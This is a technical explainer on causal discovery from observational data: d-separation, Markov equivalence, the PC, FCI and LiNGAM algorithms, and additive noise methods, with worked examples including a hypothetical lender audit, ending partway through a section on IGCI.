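# Causal discovery from observational data, and its limits in auditing AI systems

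## What does a causal graph claim that a set of correlations does not?

Causal discovery is a branch of statistics and computer science that covers methods for inferring which variables cause which from observational data, meaning data in which no experimenter set the variables' values. Such data might be a table with one row per patient or loan application. The output is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. It is also called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because its arrows never form a loop. Epidemiologists, economists and geneticists have used causal graphs for decades, and people who audit AI systems for discrimination have adopted them more recently.

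The usual fairness metrics compare groups. Demographic parity compares their acceptance rates, and equalized odds compares their error rates. A gap on either metric is an association. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a gap in error rates may come from an acceptable factor such as education or from discrimination, and the metric is the same in both cases. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, argue that an evaluation of fairness often has to establish both that outcomes differ and why. Analysts often use a causal graph to move from testing for unfairness to testing for discrimination, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), but people must first agree on the graph. Discovery algorithms are appealing because they are meant to infer the graph from the data.

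### Observation and intervention

People with tar-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than people with clean ones. In *Computation and Causation*, Scheines imagines a health campaign that responds to this correlation by giving people a soap that dissolves tar. Nobody would expect it to work, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, and the soap removes only the stains. This explanation relies on knowledge about smoking. The correlation could be just as strong if the stains themselves caused the cancer.

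Handing out the soap is an intervention, meaning that somebody sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. This is usually written do(X = x). The conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ describes the people in whom X happened to equal x, while $P(y \mid do(x))$ describes what would happen if someone set X to x for everybody. For stains and cancer these are different numbers. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that observational data alone are never enough to derive one from the other, even with an unlimited sample, because the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution would change if outside conditions changed. He writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", one that observational data cannot test. One of his examples of a causal question is whether data can prove an employer guilty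 of hiring discrimination.

A causal graph is a way of writing such assumptions down. It stands for a set of equations, one per variable:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{parents of } X_i,\ \varepsilon_i)$$

The parents of $X_i$ are the variables with arrows into it. The noise term $\varepsilon_i$ represents everything else that affects $X_i$, and the noise terms of different variables are independent of one another. The equals sign here means "is determined by", which it does not mean in algebra. If x is a disease and y its symptom, we can rearrange y = βx + u as x = (y − u)/β, which is equally correct but seems to make the symptom a cause of the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows next to his equations to rule out that reading.

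Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines an intervention on X as replacing X's equation with the constant x. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows unchanged. Zhang (2022), in *Computational causal discovery*, calls this a hard intervention, as opposed to a soft one, which keeps X's usual causes and adds an independent influence on X.

An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. On Scheines's definition, this is true if one could change the probability distribution of Y by switching X from one value to another while holding all the other variables in the graph fixed, for at least one choice of the fixed values. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, so adding one that lies between X and Y may replace the single arrow with two. Scheines concedes that the definition is circular as a philosophical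 account of causation, since to set a variable is already to cause something. He prefers it because it gets the direction of causation right, which in his view the attempts to reduce causation to logic or probability do not.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one. Pearl treats an arrow as only allowing for some influence, with its strength to be determined from the data, whereas omitting the arrow means claiming that the direct influence is zero.

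### Chains, forks and colliders

Two arrows can connect three variables in three basic arrangements. These differ in what happens when an analyst conditions on the middle variable, that is, looks only at cases where it has a given value.

In a chain, such as exposure → infection → symptoms, every pair of variables is dependent. Infection is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between the other two. Among people who are all infected, or all uninfected, knowing who was exposed does not help predict who has symptoms. Conditioning on the mediator makes exposure and symptoms independent.

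In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, called a confounder. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, give the example of a mixed sample of lead and copper pennies. Density and electrical conductivity are dependent in the mixture because the metal affects both, but they are independent among the copper pennies alone. As in the chain, conditioning on the middle variable removes the dependence.

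In a collider, by contrast, two causes share an effect, and conditioning on that effect can make independent causes dependent. In Pearl's example, two fair coins are tossed, so the chance of tails on the first is 1/2 whatever the second shows. If a truthful witness then reports that at least one coin shows tails, the chance of tails on the first rises to 2/3. It also now depends on the second coin. If the second shows heads, the first must be tails, but if the second shows tails, the chance for the first is 1/2 again. Conditioning on an effect of the common effect can also create dependence.

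"Control for everything you have" is bad advice because one of those variables may be a collider, a common effect of two others, and conditioning on a collider can make its causes correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. An analyst can also condition on a collider without noticing. An auditor who receives records of only hired applicants has conditioned on being hired, so two qualities that helped people get hired may well be correlated in those records even if they are unrelated among all applicants.

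### d-separation and three assumptions

Real graphs have more than three variables, and two variables may have several paths between them. A path is any route along the edges, whichever way the arrows point. A mediator or confounder on a path transmits dependence until the analyst conditions on it. A collider blocks dependence until the analyst conditions on it or on one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent, given the variables the analyst conditioned on.

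The formal version, d-separation, is due to Pearl and his students. Let X, Y and Z be disjoint sets of variables. In the wording of Pearl's 1995 paper, lightly simplified, Z blocks a path if some variable w on the path satisfies one of two conditions:

- w is a collider on the path, and neither w nor any of its descendants is in Z;
- w is not a collider on the path, and w is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path from a variable in X to a variable in Y.

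The tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) includes an exercise with seven variables in a row, x – r – s – t – u – v – y, where arrows collide only at t, and t has a further effect p. With no conditioning, x and y are d-separated because the collider blocks the only path between them. Conditioning on r and p connects s to y, because p is an effect of the collider. But x stays d-separated from u, because r blocks the path between x and t.

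Data can count against a causal graph because d-separation identifies independences that the graph implies. Pearl counts seven causal assumptions in the simple chain Z → X → Y, one for each missing arrow and each missing hidden common cause. Observational data can't test any of the seven alone, but together they imply that Z and Y are independent at each value of X, which a dataset can contradict. A contradiction shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

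Discovery runs the inference backwards, from independences in the data to the graph, and for that it needs assumptions that tie the two together. The Markov condition, as Spirtes and colleagues state it, is that each variable is independent of everything except its own descendants and parents, given its parents. For a DAG this comes to the same thing as saying that every d-separation in the graph holds as an independence in the data's distribution. It also means that the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

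$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. It rules out, for instance, two causal paths whose effects exactly cancel. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. Any of these assumptions may be false for a given dataset.

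### Different graphs, same independences

Suppose all three assumptions hold and the sample is unlimited. The graph may still be out of reach. Here are four graphs on the same three variables:

| Graph | What it implies about A and C | What changes if someone sets B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | independent given B | C only |
| A ← B ← C | independent given B | A only |
| A ← B → C | independent given B | A and C |
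| A → B ← C | independent, but dependent given B | neither |

The two chains and the fork imply one and the same independence, and no other. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show how deep the agreement goes. Write out the product of factors for each of the three graphs, and Bayes' rule converts any one into the others:

$$P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid b) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)\,P(c \mid b) = P(c)\,P(b \mid c)\,P(a \mid b)$$

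These three graphs can generate exactly the same distributions. The collider has the factors $P(a)\,P(c)\,P(b \mid a, c)$, which the same conversion cannot produce from the other graphs' factors. The last column of the table has a different entry for each of the four graphs, so an experimenter who could set B would be able to tell them all apart. Someone who only observes the variables can single out only the collider, even with a million rows of data.

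All the graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. Later writers call the undirected links the skeleton and these colliders v-structures. A single graph can represent the whole class by keeping an arrow where all the members agree on the direction and leaving the edge undirected where they differ. This graph is usually called a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG (Zanga, Ozkirimli and Stella, 2023, *A Survey on Causal Discovery*). For the two chains and the fork, it is A – B – C, with no arrowheads.

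Verma and Pearl, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, credited the equivalence problem to Clark Glymour, a philosopher. Glymour's group had come to it from the social sciences. Scheines recalls starting a doctorate with him in 1982 on the linear models that sociologists use, looking for a general rule connecting the shape of a model to the correlations it implies. Around 1988 the group came across Pearl's work on networks for reasoning under uncertainty in AI and found that d-separation was the rule they needed. By 1990 both groups had algorithms for recovering a graph from independences. The PC algorithm of Spirtes and Glymour, which Huber, in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, dates to 1991, made the search faster. Spirtes and colleagues then published a book whose first page lists causal questions common in statistics textbooks, including whether discrimination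 caused the lower admission rate of women to graduate programs at the University of California.

The founders of causal discovery were arguing against most statisticians, who held that correlation does not imply causation and left the matter there. Scheines agrees with them about two variables. If X and Y are correlated, independence tests cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X. He objects that the profession generalised from two variables to any number. With three variables, suppose that X and Z are independent while Y depends on each of them. Then the Markov condition and faithfulness are enough to conclude that Y causes neither X nor Z, even if there may be hidden common causes. This causal conclusion requires no experiment, but it doesn't quite contradict Pearl's rule, because faithfulness is also a causal assumption, as Pearl says of discovery methods in a footnote. The algorithms let an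 analyst replace some specific assumptions about which variable affects which with a general one about how graphs relate to data.

### From a graph to an effect estimate

With a graph in hand, an analyst can sometimes compute the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. The simplest case is a measured confounder Z, with arrows into both X and Y, where X may also affect Y. The joint distribution is $P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z)$. Setting X from outside removes the middle factor, since Z no longer has any influence on X. Summing what remains over the values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

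$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ differs from this sum only in its weights, which are $P(z \mid x)$ instead of $P(z)$. The correction therefore weights each value of Z by its share of the whole population instead of its share among people with X = x.

Pearl proved that the formula holds for any set of variables Z that meets his back-door criterion. Z must contain no descendant of X, and it must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Both conditions depend on the arrows in the graph, so an analyst cannot check them against a table of correlations.

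Suppose we want to know whether marital status affects approval by a hypothetical lender's model. Half of the applicants work full time. Of these, 80% are married, compared with 20% of the others. The model approves 70% of full-time workers and 30% of the others, and within each group it approves married and unmarried people at the same rate. Overall, it approves 62% of married applicants (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%) and 38% of unmarried ones, a gap of 24 percentage points.

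Suppose first that marriage leads people to work full time, so the graph is marriage → hours → approval. Hours are then a mediator, and marriage has no causes in the graph, so there is nothing to adjust for. Setting everyone to married would give an approval rate of 62%, and setting everyone to unmarried would give 38%, so the effect is the full 24 points. An auditor who adjusted for hours anyway would wrongly compute an effect of zero.

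If full-time work instead makes people more likely to marry, one arrow reverses and the graph becomes marriage ← hours → approval. Hours are now a confounder, so the formula replaces the weights of 80% and 20% with 50% and 50%. The approval rate is then 50% whether everyone is married or no one is, so marriage has no effect on approval. The first graph is a chain and this one is a fork. They are Markov equivalent, so the lender's records fit both equally well.

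An auditor would normally also want to allow for a direct arrow from marital status to approval. All three variables are then linked, so the graph implies no independence among them, and all six ways of directing the edges without a loop belong to a single equivalence class. Independence tests on these three variables therefore cannot determine the direction of any edge, and the auditor needs another source to learn whether hours are a confounder or a mediator.

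## How do constraint-based algorithms turn independence tests into arrows?

The PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a constraint-based method, which means it builds a graph from the results of conditional independence tests. Many other constraint-based methods use it as their first step. PC first decides which pairs of variables have an edge between them, then looks for the directions of those edges.

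A small artificial system shows how this works. X and Y are independent, each with variance 1, and two further variables depend on them:

$$Z = X + Y + \varepsilon_Z, \qquad W = Z + \varepsilon_W$$

Both noise terms have variance 1, and all the variables are normally distributed. The true graph is X → Z ← Y and Z → W. An analyst who knows none of this has only the correlations: 0 between X and Y, 0.577 between Z and each of X and Y, 0.5 between W and each of X and Y, and 0.866 between Z and W. We assume for now that the sample is unlimited, so these numbers are exact.

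### Deleting edges

PC begins with the complete graph, in which an undirected edge joins every pair of variables. It deletes the edge between two variables once it finds that they are independent given some set of other variables, which may be empty. This is justified because, under faithfulness, no conditioning set makes a variable independent of its direct cause. If neither variable directly causes the other and there are no hidden common causes, some set d-separates them, and the Markov condition implies that they are independent given that set.

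PC gets the same result as trying every conditioning set for every pair of variables, but with far fewer tests, as Colombo and Maathuis (2012) explain in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*. With 20 variables, trying every set would mean up to 262,144 sets for each of 190 pairs. If two variables have no arrow between them, the parents of one of the two are enough to d-separate them. PC can't tell which variables are parents, but parents are always neighbours, and PC never deletes a true edge as long as the test results are correct. So it only has to condition on sets of variables that are still neighbours of one of the pair.

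PC first tests every pair of variables with no conditioning, then tests the pairs still joined by an edge given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. Each deleted edge leaves its two variables with fewer neighbours, which reduces the number of later tests. The search stops when no variable has enough neighbours left to form a conditioning set of the next size. Whenever PC deletes an edge, it stores the conditioning set that made the two variables independent, called their separating set.

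In the example, the tests use partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two variables after removing what each shares linearly with the conditioning variables. With one conditioning variable the formula is

$$\rho_{XW \mid Z} = \frac{\rho_{XW} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{WZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{WZ}^2)}}$$

The numerator here is 0.5 − 0.577 × 0.866, which is zero. The table shows the main tests that PC runs. It omits most of the tests involving Y because Y is related to Z and W in the same way as X is.

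| Pair | Conditioning set | Partial correlation | What PC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | none | 0 | deletes the edge, stores the empty set |
| X, W | Z | 0 | deletes the edge, stores {Z} |
| Y, W | Z | 0 | deletes the edge, stores {Z} |
| X, Z | W | 0.333 | keeps the edge |
| X, Z | Y | 0.707 | keeps the edge |
| Z, W | X | 0.816 | keeps the edge |
| X, Z | Y and W | 0.5 | keeps the edge |
| Z, W | X and Y | 0.707 | keeps the edge |

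The edges that remain are X – Z, Y – Z and Z – W, which is the correct skeleton.

The PC algorithm's running time depends mostly on how many neighbours the variables have. *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* (Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2008) bounds the worst case at roughly $p^q$ steps, where p is the number of variables and q is the largest number of neighbours any of them has. PC can handle thousands of variables when the graph is sparse, but it soon becomes impractical when the graph is dense.

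### From separating sets to arrows

PC now looks for triples A – B – C in which A and C have no edge between them, and checks whether B is in the separating set it stored for A and C. If B is not in the set, PC marks B as a collider by drawing A → B ← C. If B is in the set, B is not a collider, and PC leaves both edges undirected for now.

In a chain or fork, only conditioning on B blocks the path through it, so every set that separates A from C must contain B. If B is a collider, conditioning on it would open the path, so no separating set can contain it. Any separating set therefore shows whether B is a collider, and PC can use the first one it finds.

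In the example, the stored set for X and Y is empty. It doesn't contain Z, so PC draws X → Z ← Y. This rule relies on X and Y being dependent given Z, and here their partial correlation given Z is (0 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = −0.5. PC never computes this number, because it deleted the edge between X and Y before conditioning on any variable. For X and W the stored set is {Z}, so Z is not a collider between them.

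More arrows follow from the ones already found. Three rules, which Christopher Meek proved complete in 1995, give the consequences:

- If A → B – C, and A and C have no edge between them, draw B → C. The opposite arrow would make B a collider, and PC would already have found it.
- If A → B → C and A – C, draw A → C. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
- If A – B, A – C → B and A – D → B, and C and D have no edge between them, draw A → B. With B → A instead, avoiding a loop would require both C → A and D → A, and A would then be a collider that PC had missed.

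PC applies the rules until none of them changes anything. Some descriptions list a fourth rule, which matters only if the analyst has fixed some arrows in advance.

The first rule orients the last edge of the example. X → Z is an arrow, Z – W is undirected, and no edge joins X and W, so PC draws Z → W. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference Lecture 12*, goes through a graph of the same shape and explains that W → Z would make Z a collider between X and W. X and W would then be independent without any conditioning, but their correlation is 0.5.

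PC recovers the whole graph here because no other graph implies the same independences. In general, it outputs a CPDAG, which may leave some edges undirected. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that PC returns exactly the CPDAG of the true graph if the distribution is faithful to that graph, there are no hidden common causes, and every independence test gives the correct answer.

Now suppose that nobody had recorded Y, but the data on X, Z and W are the same. PC deletes the edge between X and W and stores {Z}, as before. Z is in the set, so it is not a collider. PC has no other triple to examine, and none of Meek's rules applies because each needs an arrow to start from. The output is X – Z – W with no arrowheads, which is consistent with both chains and the fork.

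PC could orient the edge between Z and W only because the data included Y, a second, independent cause of Z. An analyst might well have dropped Y, because it adds nothing to a prediction of W once Z is known. Without a collider somewhere in the graph, PC cannot orient any edge, however strong the correlations are.

### How a test decides

In a finite sample, correlations between independent variables are almost never exactly zero, so PC needs a cutoff. For normally distributed data, Kalisch and Bühlmann use a standard test known as Fisher's z. It transforms the sample partial correlation r and scales it by the sample size n and the number k of conditioning variables:

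$$T = \sqrt{n - k - 3}\;\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right|$$

If the two variables are independent given the others, T exceeds 1.96 in about 5% of samples. At the conventional significance level α = 0.05, PC therefore keeps the edge if T is above 1.96 and deletes it otherwise. With 100 rows and one conditioning variable, PC deletes the edge when the sample partial correlation is between about −0.197 and 0.197. A partial correlation of −0.5 gives T ≈ 5.4, so PC would easily detect a dependence of that size.

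PC uses significance tests in an unusual way, because it treats a failure to reject independence as independence. Normally a nonsignificant result leaves the question open, since the effect may be absent or the sample may be too small to show it. Zanga and colleagues state PC's rule explicitly, writing that a p-value above α implies that the variables are independent.

Suppose the true partial correlation is 0.1, a weak but real direct effect. With 100 rows, a single test conditioning on one other variable would lead PC to delete this edge in about five samples out of six. An analyst who chose a stricter significance level to be careful would make this error more likely, because at α = 0.01 the cutoff rises from 0.197 to 0.257. A missing arrow is a causal claim, so a small sample or a low α can lead PC to claim that there is no direct effect merely because evidence is lacking. In an audit,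 the missing arrow might be the one from a protected attribute to a decision.

When PC wrongly deletes an edge, the separating set it stores may also cause it to orient other edges incorrectly. Variants such as conservative PC therefore check several separating sets before orienting a collider.

### Tests for other kinds of data

PC can use any conditional independence test. The choice matters because a zero partial correlation guarantees independence only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the variables are jointly normal. If X is symmetric around zero and W = X², their correlation is zero although X determines W. PC with Fisher's z would delete the edge between them, and more data would not help.

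*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sorts the tests in use into six families. Partial correlation is the fastest and most widely available, implemented in all seven software libraries the paper examines. For categorical variables such as marital status, contingency-table tests compare the number of cases in each cell with the number expected under independence. These tests run short of data as the conditioning set grows. Five conditioning variables with four categories each divide the records into 1,024 groups, many of which may be nearly empty.

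Regression tests fit one model that predicts Y from the conditioning variables alone and another that also includes X, then check whether X improves the fit. They can handle mixed data, such as income alongside marital status, but they generally detect only an effect on the average of Y, and only if the model has the right form. Another option for mixed data is to sort the continuous variables into bins and use a contingency table. Averin and colleagues point out that this changes the hypothesis, because independence of the binned variables differs from independence of the original ones.

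The remaining families assume less about the form of the relationship:

- **Kernel tests** map the variables into a space of many nonlinear features, remove what the conditioning variables explain there, and measure the dependence that is left. The best-known one, KCI, takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, though faster approximations exist.
- **Nearest-neighbour tests** estimate how much information X and Y share given the conditioning variables, using the distances between similar records. They then shuffle the values of X many times to see how large the estimate would be by chance.
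- **Machine-learning tests** include one that predicts X and Y separately from the conditioning variables, with any regression method, and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

Flexible tests need more data and computation, and PC may run thousands of them. Tests that train a generative model to produce artificial values of X given the conditioning variables are especially demanding, because each new test may require a new model. In *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train one model of all the variables together. For each test, they hold the conditioning variables at their observed values and use the model to generate the rest. They also run a faster test first, so that the slower one has fewer edges to examine.

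Every useful test of conditional independence relies on assumptions about the data. Averin and colleagues cite a theorem, published by Shah and Peters in 2020, about tests that keep their false alarm rate below α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent. Such a test detects a real dependence no more often than it raises false alarms. A useful test therefore has to rule out some distributions in advance, for example by assuming that relationships are smooth or linear. This is also true of "nonparametric" tests, although the name can obscure it.

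### Searching by score

Score-based methods replace the separate tests with a single number for how well a whole graph fits the data. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, $k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$, where $\hat{L}$ is the highest likelihood the graph can give the data and k is the number of parameters it needs; lower values are better. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no edges, repeatedly adds the edge that improves the score most, and then removes edges while that improves the score. The newer Best Order Score Search (BOSS) looks for a good ordering of the variables from causes to effects, choosing each variable's parents from those before it. With unlimited data and a suitable score, both recover the same CPDAG as PC, under the same assumptions. They can't do better because all graphs in an equivalence class fit any data equally well with the same number of parameters,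 so the usual scores are identical for them. Only further assumptions, such as about the shape of the noise, can distinguish these graphs.

### Hidden causes and selected records

PC and GES both assume causal sufficiency, so an unmeasured common cause can make their arrows wrong. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple case. One hidden variable affects both A and B, and another affects both B and C. A and C are independent, and B is statistically dependent on each of them. PC therefore returns A → B ← C, even with unlimited data and perfect tests. But neither A nor C affects B, so intervening on A would not change B.

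The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) allows for any number of hidden common causes. It also allows for selection, where an unmeasured variable determines which records enter the dataset, as when an auditor receives only hired applicants' records. FCI still assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness for the full graph, including the hidden variables.

FCI starts with the same edge deletions as PC. These may leave too many edges, because when there are hidden variables, conditioning on neighbours is not always enough to separate two variables. FCI therefore runs a second round of tests, with conditioning sets that can include variables further away in the graph. It then marks both ends of each remaining edge with a circle, meaning "undetermined". FCI uses the separating sets to turn some circles into arrowheads, by the same reasoning about colliders as in PC, and then applies further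 rules to work out what these arrowheads imply. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) lists eleven rules. The original five find every arrowhead that the independences determine, and six later ones find the remaining tails and identify selection.

The result is called a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Its marks refer to causation in general, including through other variables, whereas an arrow in a DAG stands for a direct effect. Leaving selection aside except in the last row, the edges mean the following:

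| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, and B does not cause A. They may also have a hidden common cause. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other. They have a hidden common cause. |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A. Either A causes B, or they have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| A o–o B | The data settle none of this. |
| A — B | Both A and B affect which records are in the dataset. |

The plain line in the last row is easy to misread because the same line in a CPDAG means that the direction is unknown. A PAG marks an unknown direction with a circle at each end of the edge.

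For the case with two hidden variables, FCI returns A o→ B ←o C. The arrowheads at B correctly indicate that B causes neither A nor C. The circles leave open whether A and C cause B. Scheines's three-variable argument, which also allowed for hidden common causes, reached the same conclusion about B.

FCI can sometimes show that a hidden common cause exists. Colombo and colleagues describe a system where A affects B, D affects C, and a hidden variable affects both B and C. A is independent of C, and B is independent of D. The first independence requires an arrowhead at B on the edge between B and C, and the second requires one at C, so FCI returns B ↔ C. No DAG on the four measured variables implies exactly the independences in this system, so PC has no correct graph to return. In the software that Colombo and Maathuis tested, one arrowhead overwrote the other, so the direction of the edge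 depended on which triple the program processed last.

In the example with X, Y, Z and W, FCI returns X o→ Z ←o Y and Z → W. Unlike PC, it does not conclude that X and Y cause Z, since hidden variables could explain both associations. It keeps the arrow from Z to W, and here we can also rule out a hidden common cause of Z and W. Such a cause would make Z a collider between X and the hidden variable, so conditioning on Z would make X and W dependent, but their partial correlation given Z is zero. Observational data can therefore support a causal claim even when some relevant variables are unmeasured, provided that faithfulness holds and the graph has enough structure around the relevant edge.

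Without Y, FCI returns X o–o Z o–o W. If we ignore selection, the only causal conclusion left is that Z causes at least one of X and W.

The extra tests make FCI slow on large graphs, and tests with many conditioning variables have little power. RFCI (Really Fast Causal Inference) uses fewer tests and smaller conditioning sets. Colombo and colleagues proved that its causal claims are still correct with unlimited data, although it may make fewer of them. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) argue in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* that extra tests also increase the risk of error, because the more conditioning sets FCI tries for a pair of dependent variables, the more likely it is to find one that wrongly appears to make them independent. Their algorithm FCIT starts from a graph found by BOSS and runs only the tests that this graph suggests are needed. A cruder method from the same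 paper, LV-Dumb, runs no tests for hidden variables and simply converts the BOSS graph into a PAG. It can never show a hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow, but in their simulations it was often about as accurate as FCIT.

Because FCI allows for hidden variables, its output may give an auditor very little information. If marital status, working hours and approval are all linked in the lender's records, PC would return three undirected edges. FCI would return three edges with a circle at every end, leaving open whether marital status affects approval at all or a hidden variable accounts for the association.

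## How can data on two variables show which one is the cause?

Pairwise methods use the shape of two correlated variables' joint distribution to try to infer which is the cause. Independence tests cannot determine the direction without data on other variables. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, illustrate the task with a scatter plot of the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations. The axes are unlabeled, so a method has to infer from the points alone that altitude is the cause.

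The shape of the joint distribution helps identify the cause only if we add an assumption. Take the ages and heights of children. A child's height percentile for its age is independent of age by construction, and age and percentile together determine height. Height is therefore a function of age and independent noise, as the graph age → height requires. But we could also compute each child's age percentile among children of the same height, and write age as a function of height and independent noise. Mooij and colleagues show that this construction works in both directions for any two variables whose joint distribution has a positive density. Because both directions fit when any function is allowed, a pairwise method has to rule out some possibilities in advance, and the methods differ mainly in which ones they rule out.

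### Straight lines and non-normal noise

Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, in 2006. It assumes that effects are linear and noise is independent. With two variables, it also requires that the cause, the noise or both are not normally distributed.

Suppose X and N are independent, each is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and Y = X + N. There are four equally likely cases:

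| X | N | Y | Residual of Y after regressing on X | Residual of X after regressing on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and a residual of N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2, since the covariance is 1 and the variance of Y is 2. The residual is then X − Y/2, which equals (X − N)/2. It is uncorrelated with Y, as least-squares residuals always are with the predictor, but it still depends on Y, because it is 0 whenever Y is 2 or −2 and it is 1 or −1 whenever Y is 0. No equation of the form "X = bY + independent noise" fits these data, so under LiNGAM's assumptions X is the cause.

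Now suppose instead that X and N are normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The residual is still (X − N)/2 and still uncorrelated with Y, but because the two are jointly normal, they are now also independent. Among cases with Y = y, X is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, whatever y is. So X = Y/2 + independent noise has the same form as the true equation and gives the same data. The two equations still imply different results for interventions, because setting Y from outside would not change X, although the reversed equation implies that it would.

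The method can get the direction wrong when its assumption of a straight-line relationship fails. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)*, simulated pairs in which X caused Y through a power curve, with the exponent controlling how far the curve departed from a line. They generated 100 datasets of 3,000 rows for each exponent and ran DirectLiNGAM, a common version of the method. It found the right direction in every dataset at exponents of 1 and 1.2, but the wrong direction in every dataset at exponents from 1.25 to 1.5.

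A straight line fitted to a slight curve leaves the bend in the residuals, so they depend on X. LiNGAM compares this dependence in the two directions and picks the direction where it is weaker. If the bend makes the dependence stronger in the true direction than in the false one, LiNGAM returns the false one every time. Analysts often check a result by bootstrapping, which means rerunning the method on random resamples of the rows. Here the check would repeat the error, because the resamples have the same bend.

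### Curves with additive noise

Additive noise models, which Hoyer and colleagues proposed in 2009, allow the effect to be a curved function of the cause. The restriction is on the noise, which must be added on afterwards:

$$Y = f(X) + E, \qquad E \text{ independent of } X$$

As X changes, the distribution of Y may shift up or down, but its spread and shape stay the same. The distribution of X, however, usually changes in spread or shape as Y changes.

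For example, suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is X² plus a little noise. Regressing Y on X recovers the parabola and leaves the noise. When we regress X on Y instead, positive and negative values of X are equally common at every value of Y, so the best prediction of X is always 0 and the residual is X itself. This residual clearly depends on Y, since it is close to 0 when Y is near 0 and close to 1 or −1 when Y is near 1.

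The usual procedure fits a flexible regression in each direction, measures how much the residuals depend on the predictor, and returns the direction with less dependence. The standard measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares the joint distribution with what it would be under independence. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the variables are independent. Mooij and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure finds the right direction with unlimited data if an additive noise model holds in only one direction.

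That condition nearly always holds if the data come from an additive noise model. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2009 that the exceptions fall into five classes, one of which is a linear relationship between normally distributed variables. The condition always holds if the curve sends two different values of the cause to the same value of the effect, as a parabola does. Zhang and Hyvärinen also extended the approach to post-nonlinear models, where an invertible function distorts the sum of the curve and the noise, as a measuring instrument might.

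The theorem is about which equations fit a distribution. It doesn't prove that noise is additive in real causal relationships, and inferring causation from it takes another step. If Y caused X, the data would fit an additive noise model from X to Y only by a special coincidence between the distribution of Y and the way X depends on Y. Mooij and colleagues make the empirical assumption that such coincidences don't occur, as a kind of Occam's razor.

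If the noise is not additive, the method can do much worse than guessing. For example, household spending probably varies more among rich households than among poor ones, so the residuals would depend on income even if income is the cause. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) includes results for RESIT, an additive noise method, on several simulated collections of 100 pairs each. RESIT is right on all 100 pairs in two collections with additive noise. In two others, where the size of the noise depends on the cause, it is right on 3 pairs in one and 5 in the other.

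Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, reviewed the main papers and programs and found that many compare two dependence scores and return a direction with no error rate. Prakash et al. propose testing each direction separately instead. If the test rejects only one direction, the data favour the other. If it rejects both, some assumption is probably false. If it rejects neither, the data cannot separate the two, perhaps because the sample is small or the relationship is close to linear and normal. The last two outcomes are inconclusive, and a method that always picks the direction with the lower score cannot report them.

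### When the cause and the mechanism are unrelated

Additive noise methods can't identify the cause when Y is an increasing function of X with no noise, because regressions in both directions fit perfectly. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) was designed for this case. It assumes that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the shape of the function that maps the cause to the effect.

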